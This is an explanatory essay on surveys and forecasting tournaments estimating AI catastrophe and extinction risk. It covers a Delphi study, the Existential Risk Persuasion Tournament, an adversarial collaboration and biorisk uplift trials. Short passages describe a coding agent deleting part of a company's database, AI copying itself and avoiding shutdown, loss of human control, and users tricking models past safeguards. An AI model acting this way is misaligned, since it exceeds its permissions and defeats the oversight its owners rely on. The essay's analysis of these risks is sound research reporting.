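Rob Bensinger ran the 2021 survey while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI. He sent it to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts shared it at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley. In answer to another question, the median probability of the same loss of value as a result of too little technical safety research was 20%. Individual answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

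Bensinger, who works in the field himself, overestimated how worried his colleagues were. He predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give an answer above 10% to the question about safety research, but only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did.

His questions were about whether the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, not about extinction. A future could meet that description even if everyone in it lived well, and one respondent wrote that they would have given a lower number if only terrible futures counted.

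The gap between 10% and 30% is odd, because the first two surveys took place nine months apart and went to several of the same organisations. The 2020 question also covered more, including deliberate misuse of AI, so its median should have been higher if anything. Part of the gap comes from MIRI's staff, who made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, with a median of 70%, but only one of 43 in 2020. Yet leaving out MIRI's staff and everyone who named no employer only lowers the 2021 median to 26%. The answer format may explain some of the rest. Bensinger let people write any number, while the 2020 questionnaire offered a list of percentages, 14 of them below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

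The 2026 survey has the simplest question, but the question did not mention AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that could end humanity or its control of its future by 2100. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, though one put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as "disempowerment". One did not count a future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even without today's humans. Half the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more.

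The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, runs the summit and invites leaders in the field. One researcher guessed that the people it invites represent only about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another wondered whether enough of the leading figures came from MIRI, the campaign to pause AI, or academic machine learning. More people from the first two groups would probably have raised the median, and more academics might have lowered it.

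Specialists also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, which is what they should know best if the reactor analogy holds. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among five scenarios and "other". The scenarios included a single hostile AI that quickly takes over the world, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. The medians for the five scenarios were close together, at 10% to 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. But every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios no more than 10% each. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

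These views change. In 2020, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the scenario of a single hostile AI since entering the field, though Clarke and colleagues note that some may have come to expect a different catastrophe first. At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort put into stopping people from using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by AI itself.

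### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In the largest study of specialists, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 people from 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI over the five years to late 2030, but did not ask them about extinction. They used the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed early in the Cold War to forecast how technology would change warfare.

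The Delphi method is meant to prevent committee members from deferring to whoever is most senior or most confident. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features: participants answer anonymously, they see a summary of everyone's answers before answering again, and the organisers combine the final answers into a statistical score for the group. He reported that opinions usually converge, mostly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy improved where RAND could check the answers.

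For the AI study, panellists gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add written reasons. They rated only the risks they said they knew about. In October they saw charts of the whole panel's ratings, along with the anonymous comments, and could change their answers. They did this again in November, and 214 of the 272 panellists finished all three rounds.

Panellists could argue through their comments without meeting. On the risk that AI might pursue its own goals, some wrote that AI has no goals. Another replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a larger task. This panellist argued that, whether or not that counts as having a goal, the system was working towards something its owners did not want.

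Once panellists have seen one another's answers, their judgements are no longer independent in Goldman's sense. Reading a good argument can still improve someone's estimate, but agreement in the third round is weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been in the first round.

Saeri and colleagues recruited panellists by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asking participants to nominate colleagues, approaching professional networks, and publishing a form on which people could nominate themselves. The emails and colleagues' nominations reached 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. Up to 109 of the 272 panellists therefore came through the networks or the self-nomination form.

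Every panellist needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a policy think tank, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. 228 people had both. The rules set no requirement for how large a candidate thought the risks were. Specialists in discrimination, privacy and environmental harm also qualified, so the panel was much broader than the summit and could include the ethics researchers Margaret Mitchell thought AI Impacts had missed. Only nine panellists said they worked at a frontier AI company.

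To judge severity, each panellist divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks that the panel rated most severe.

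| Risk | Panellists with expertise | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
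| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, designing weapons and hacking, whether the harm comes from criminals, an accident or the AI system's own aims. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones was a separate risk, at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic efforts. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. All the panellists picked the three risks that worried them most, and no more than 27% of them picked any one risk.

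### Why 21.5% is not a chance of extinction

Most of the harms covered by the panel's 21.5% are far smaller than extinction, so its closeness to the summit's 25% doesn't show that specialists roughly agree. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody would also count, as would a total surveillance state. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of these risks already cost more than that every year.

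Suppose two panellists both answer 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The first gives 16% to huge financial losses with few deaths, 5.4% to at least a million deaths but not extinction, and 0.1% to extinction. The second gives the same outcomes 5%, 6.5% and 10%. Their answers look identical in the results, although the second thinks extinction is a hundred times as likely as the first does.

The panel's estimates also stop in 2030, whereas the summit's run to 2100. The 21.5% applies only if nobody adds safeguards, but people at the summit could allow for whatever safeguards they expected. The 21.5% is also a mean, while the 25% is a median.

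Adding up the panel's figures to get an overall chance of catastrophe doesn't work either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they were all descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be close to 10%. The categories do overlap, since an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against combining the figures. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says in it that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of 10% as intolerable. That may well be true, but the panel's 10% is an average of panellists' beliefs rather than a measured risk.

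Saeri and colleagues say much the same. They call their panellists "AI risk specialists, not forecasters" and warn that the estimates may be poorly calibrated, so events the panel gives a 20% chance might happen more or less often than that. Forecasters with good records often give much lower probabilities for extreme outcomes. People who nominate themselves for a study of AI risk may also be more worried than other experts. Panellists rated only their own subjects, where their concern may be greatest.

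The team chose specialists anyway because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. Their knowledge is a better reason to trust the panel's ranking of the risks than its percentages. Even the ranking is uncertain, since the intervals for the first and last risks in the table overlap.

The main objection to relying on specialists is that people who conclude the risk is small are less likely to become or remain specialists. A reactor-safety engineer who finds a design safe can approve it and go on to the next. Someone who studies extinction from AI for a year and decides that the danger is tiny has good reason to find other work, and after that nobody will survey them as a specialist. The problem is clearest among people invited to a summit on existential security. It affects evaluators less, because reporting reassuring results is part of their job.

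## The case for forecasters with a proven record

The reactor engineers were much better at explaining how a plant might fail than at estimating how often it would. Anyone who puts a number on the chance of extinction from AI is making a forecast, whatever else they know. Researchers can measure forecasting skill by collecting many predictions and comparing them with what happens, and people who know a subject well often turn out to be bad at forecasting.

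Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, produced the best-known evidence. Starting in the 1980s, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. In 2005 he reported that on average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Later results are slightly more favorable to experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, cites research by Tetlock's team in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question even 25 years ahead, although their forecasts were much less accurate at that range than at two years.

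In 2011 Tetlock and his colleagues entered a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as who would win a foreign election or whether protests would break out in a certain country. A common way to mark such answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, and luck matters less as the number of questions grows. Each year the team named the most accurate 2% superforecasters, and they generally stayed accurate in later years.

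Superforecasters have the kind of track record that Goldman thought might be the best evidence of expertise. Their opinions about AI also played no part in earning them that title, so as a group they avoid the selection effect that affects any list of AI-risk specialists.

Their record has limits, though. Amateur forecasters did about as well as professional intelligence analysts when both groups traded on prediction markets. Enthusiasts who say that superforecasters beat the analysts usually cite a comparison in which researchers used a statistical formula to combine the amateurs' answers but took the analysts' answers from a prediction market with little trading. The record also comes from short-run questions. In one set that Rosenberg and colleagues mention, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period more than 100 times as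 long.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works with the economist Ezra Karger, had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answer the same questions about threats to humanity. The experts included 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear war and 9 on climate change. To find experts, the institute wrote to universities, companies and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts judged their expertise from their publications and work history.

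The expert group mixed machine-learning researchers with AI-risk specialists, and included both well-published researchers from leading laboratories and generalists from think tanks. Of the 80 experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger, the institute's research director, calls the expert group "in many ways a convenience sample" in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

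Participants first made their forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. The institute then merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for new forecasts. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and wrote more than five million words.

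The institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts. It also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful.

### Reciprocal scoring

Bonuses like these don't work for forecasts about 2100. Few people would try harder for $10 that arrives in 78 years. And if humanity survives, forecasts of 0.4% and 3% will both get near-perfect Brier scores, about 0.00002 and 0.0009.

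For questions after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) recommends it for subjects such as long-range scenarios, where nobody can check the answers in time. Each participant gave three numbers: their own probability, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer and a prediction of the experts' answer. Suppose someone privately believes that the chance of extinction from AI is 5%, but expects the median superforecaster to say 1% and the median expert to say 4%. If the real medians are 0.38% and 3%, the score depends on how close 1% is to 0.38% and 4% is to 3%, and the private 5% doesn't affect it.

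The idea is that if the other forecasters are careful and well informed, the best way to guess their answer is to study the evidence as they would. This depends heavily on who the others are. Karger points out that someone who had to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a difficult question might just say 50%.

His team tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions it could check. One group of 500 received no reward for accuracy, a second earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group. This supports using the method where a good reference group exists, but the test can't show that superforecasters are one for questions about 2100. If everyone in the tournament made the same mistake, whoever best predicted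 that mistake would score highest.

The probabilities that people usually quote from the tournament are the participants' own, for which nobody earned a reciprocal score.

### What the two groups estimated

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians below. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000. Neither term covers disempowerment.

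| What AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts and the superforecasters disagree most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050, and about eight times by 2100.

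The experts' and superforecasters' estimates seem to diverge where people have little past data to go on. For extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record gives some idea of the frequency, both groups gave about 0.004%. They disagreed about nuclear extinction nearly as much as about AI, with nuclear experts at about 0.5% and superforecasters at 0.07%.

Even the lower estimate, a 0.38% chance of extinction, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, and a 3% chance amounts to 240 million. Superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, although they thought nuclear weapons more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

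After four months of argument, the groups had hardly converged. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the superforecasters had moved away from the experts by lowering their estimate too. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the news at the time might also explain why the experts' median fell. He recalled exchanges in which an expert deferred to the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust "one random philosopher's beliefs".

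*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. Bensinger had also overestimated how worried his fellow safety researchers were. Some participants instead blame the format, because they had already been working for months when the mixed teams formed, and they argued in comment threads rather than in conversation.

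The people with the best reciprocal scores may not be the most accurate forecasters. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure (16 people) gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) gave a median of 0.24%. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, while they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity rather than accuracy.

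The superforecasters have not proved better at the tournament's short-run questions either. On the 38 that had answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

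Readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with a much smaller group, in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration, where opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Most of the concerned group were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the effective altruism community. Rosenberg and colleagues picked the two sides because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence about superforecasters or experts in general.

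The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls. In the calls, most of which had a moderator, each person had to summarise the other's view. In a survey at the end, each side could state the other side's best arguments about as well as that side's own members did.

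They still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

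| What participants estimated | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
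| AI does severe harm within the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would worry less if it didn't happen. On average, learning the answer would close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. For each group, another informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds, which suggests the members' estimates were not fully independent.

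Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. The two sides disagreed about when AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected humanity to do badly once something more intelligent existed.

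The closer answers in the last row of the table are therefore surprising. "Severe harm" covered human extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human wellbeing, so it was a broader category than "existential catastrophe". The broader definition alone does not seem to explain the closer answers, because the groups were still far apart on whether AI would kill 60% of humanity this century. The longer period probably matters more, since the sceptics' 30%, spread evenly over a thousand years, would come to only about 2% by 2100.

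A superforecaster who gives 0.12% may well think advanced AI is dangerous but expect the danger to arrive centuries from now. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." It would be wrong to report that these people think AI is safe.

The project also weakens the idea that a good record leads to a low estimate. Several members of the concerned group had strong public records in short-run forecasting too. Anyone who wants to count only proven forecasters as experts still has to decide whether to include them.

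### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a three-year series of surveys with a much broader set of experts. It recruited people for their standing in one of four fields:

| Category | Experts | Who they are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 76 | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions, plus other researchers |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
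| Economics | 68 | 54 professors; 30 of the 68 are at top-50 institutions |
| AI policy | 119 | Staff of organisations such as Brookings, RAND, AI Now and GovAI |

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. AI-risk specialists have no category of their own, though some would qualify under policy or computer science.

The institute compared the four categories in pairs on questions about AI progress, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so economists and AI company staff, for example, hardly differ as groups. But individual experts differ a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. An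 editor who interviews only two experts about AI progress should therefore worry more about the small number than about their professions.

That may not hold for questions about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey, in which the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, the same death toll used in the 2022 tournament. Asking people recruited for their standing in economics or computer science helps to show whether the earlier gap arose because experts worry more than forecasters do, or because people who already worried about AI were more likely to join a tournament about existential risk.

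### Similar dates, different risks

The superforecasters may have given low estimates because they expected powerful AI to arrive later than the experts did. In 2022, their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, while the experts' was 2046.

By the spring of 2026 this difference had gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which artificial general intelligence meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters'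 was 2047. (A person who gives 80%, and then even odds of arrival by 2050, is giving about a 40% chance of seeing it by 2050.)

The superforecasters had also caught up in how much they expected AI to change the world. When asked to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies, both groups gave the highest probability to an impact like electricity's, and a probability of about a third to a larger one.

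People can agree on when artificial general intelligence will arrive and still disagree about the risk. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that it would arrive by 2070 and then estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, which suggests that different expected dates explained only a small part of the gap. The comparison is rough because the later question did not define extinction in the same way.

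The sceptics and the concerned group in 2023 showed the same pattern more sharply. They agreed on whether powerful AI would exist by 2100, but their estimates of when it would displace humans differed by four centuries. People disagree mostly about what will happen after such systems exist. In the 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts, even though the superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was slightly earlier than the experts'.

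## The case for specialists in security, biology, economics and philosophy

The effects of powerful AI depend on many things that neither AI researchers nor forecasters usually study, such as how terrorists choose weapons, how viruses spread and how fast governments act. For AI to cause a catastrophe, several claims must all be true, and different people are experts on different claims. A virologist should judge whether an amateur could make a dangerous virus, an intelligence analyst should judge whether anyone would try, and machine-learning researchers should not be able to outvote them, however many there are. On this view, it is a mistake to ask any one group for the overall probability of catastrophe.

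### One path, link by link

The table's example is a pandemic that somebody starts deliberately with help from AI. The probabilities are fictional and only illustrate the arithmetic. Each is the probability that a link holds if all the links above it hold.

| Link | Who knows most about it | Invented probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI models can give expert-level help with the laboratory work, and people can get round the safeguards | Machine-learning researchers and evaluators | 80% |
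| A group that wants to cause a pandemic tries to use that help | Intelligence and terrorism specialists | 20% |
| The help is enough for people with little laboratory experience to make the pathogen | Virologists and other laboratory biologists | 10% |
| The pathogen spreads widely after its release | Epidemiologists | 25% |
| Governments fail to contain it before it kills a million people | Public-health officials and political scientists | 50% |

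The chance of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 0.2%. The total rises to 0.8% if the virologist says 40% instead of 10%, and falls to 0.02% if the virologist says 1%. One specialist's estimate alone can therefore change the total by a factor of 40.

The machine-learning researcher can raise the total much less, because even certainty about the first link would only lift it from 0.2% to 0.25%. A few years earlier, when a careful researcher might have put that link at 5%, it would have been the most important number in the table. As AI improves, the remaining uncertainty is increasingly about links that AI researchers know less about.

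Multiplying the specialists' estimates also compounds their errors. If all five give figures twice as high as they should be, the product is 32 times too high. Treating one chain as the whole risk can instead make the estimate too low. A government weapons programme with trained scientists could skip the third link, and an accident could skip the second. Ten independent paths, each with a 0.2% chance, would together have a chance of about 2%. This chain also ends at a million deaths, so estimating the chance of extinction requires at least one more link, which is probably the hardest to estimate.

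### What biologists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is the closest to a survey of specialists on this path. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

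Over a decade, these annual chances of 0.3% and 1.5% add up to about 3% and 14%. But the threshold is 100,000 deaths, a hundredth of the 10 million in the national security survey, so these biologists could believe these estimates and still think extinction very unlikely.

The experts also thought that safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and the law made sellers of synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. A biologist's estimate therefore depends heavily on guessing what companies and legislators will do, which biologists don't study.

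Most participants, including the forecasters, also underestimated how soon AI would match the top virologists. They expected it to happen after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

Finding out whether such a model helps a beginner takes an experiment, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public one. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks trying to complete tasks that mimic the steps of making a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared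 with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to rule out a real benefit from AI. People with AI got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The benefit was much clearer for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI access raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. An AI researcher who saw only that result might greatly overestimate the third link. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already warned that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain.

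Laboratory biologists ought to have seen the difficulty coming. Before the trial's results were out, 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters predicted how many beginners would finish the core tasks, as Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, recount. (A wet lab is one where people handle real cells and chemicals.)

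| | Finish without AI | Finish with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts came in between. So the people whose expertise best fit the third link made the least accurate predictions about it, perhaps because they had forgotten what it is like to be a beginner. The groups were small and none of the differences was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such questions. It is better evidence that years of laboratory experience don't guarantee good predictions about other people's laboratory work.

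The virologists may yet turn out to be right about newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. It found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so some failures that looked like clumsiness were due to bad advice. In one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had planned correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded at the bench. The new analysis found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

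In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that a beginner's lack of hands-on skill is a weak protection against misuse. Other specialists think it is the main protection. When a discipline is divided like this, consulting its specialists doesn't produce a single estimate.

The trial changed people's overall estimates only slightly. Across all three groups, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned the result. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

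In a single chain, making one link five times as likely makes the total five times as likely. These respondents only about doubled theirs. The simplest explanation is that most of the risk they had in mind did not involve beginners with AI at all, since the question also covered laboratory accidents. If AI-assisted beginners account for *x* of the 0.3% and other causes for the rest, then 5*x* + (0.3 − *x*) = 0.7, so *x* is 0.1, or a third of the total. (This is rough, because medians don't add up exactly.)

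The 0.3% is also odd because AI had already passed the virology test by the time of this survey, and specialists had expected that to raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. This survey included different people from the earlier one and defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, but specialists seem to have been less worried by the achievement once it had happened than when it was hypothetical.

Specialists in biological risk have also tended to be more worried than generalists. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, they gave higher probabilities of biological catastrophe than the superforecasters did, except for natural pathogens. For those, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives medians of 0.85% for the specialists and 1% for the superforecasters.

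### What national security practitioners expect

People who study adversaries are the right experts to ask whether anyone would try to start a pandemic. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, is the most detailed recent record of their views on AI.

The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 survey invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed it, 16 of them in an interview. Of these respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. It is a nonprofit that in 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

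The report lists as a limitation that its sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue. About 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, while only 15% named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The foreword presents the sample size as a guard against bias in either direction, but inviting more people through the same networks doesn't remove a selection effect. Officers and diplomats who rarely think about AI might have given quite different answers.

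The exact wording of the questions matters, but the institute's report describes them without reprinting the questionnaire. In the report, a catastrophe kills "more than 10 million people" before 2050, which differs trivially from the "at least 10 million people" in the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement. The difference is more important for the question about losing control of AI. The report describes it as the probability that AI "operates outside human control within ten years", and the announcement adds that there is no way to regain control. An AI agent that kept running for an hour after being ordered to stop might count under the report's description but not under the announcement's.

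The announcement also says that 33% of respondents expected this to happen, but in the report 33% is the median probability that respondents gave. Half the answers lay between 15% and 75%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the lead author, at the launch, described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A median of 33% is alarming, but it means that the typical respondent thought it probably wouldn't happen.

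About a quarter of respondents (26%) put the chance of a catastrophe with 10 million deaths at 10% or more, while a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. A respondent who gives 33% to loss of control and 5% to the catastrophe must think that at most about one loss of control in seven would kill that many people. The median respondent gave the catastrophe less than 5%, and some of that must be for deliberate misuse, so the true share is probably lower than one in seven. These practitioners worry a lot about losing control of AI, but they don't seem to think that it usually ends in mass death.

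They worry more about deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. When they ranked threats to US national security, 72% put such misuse among their top three, while 39% included people gradually ceding decisions to AI. The 42 who answered the questions on nuclear weapons most feared an accident, in which a false warning or a misreading by AI leads somebody to launch during a crisis. Machine-learning authors might never think of that path, because it could happen without any great advance in AI if an overconfident commander had too little time.

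Twenty-five respondents, mostly specialists in weapons of mass destruction, answered the questions on biology and chemistry. A third said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that somebody develops a biological weapon, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. Some stressed that AI can already design pathogens. Others replied that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen is harder than designing one, and is what stops people. They also disagreed about whether small groups or governments are the main threat, which determines whether AI's help to beginners matters.

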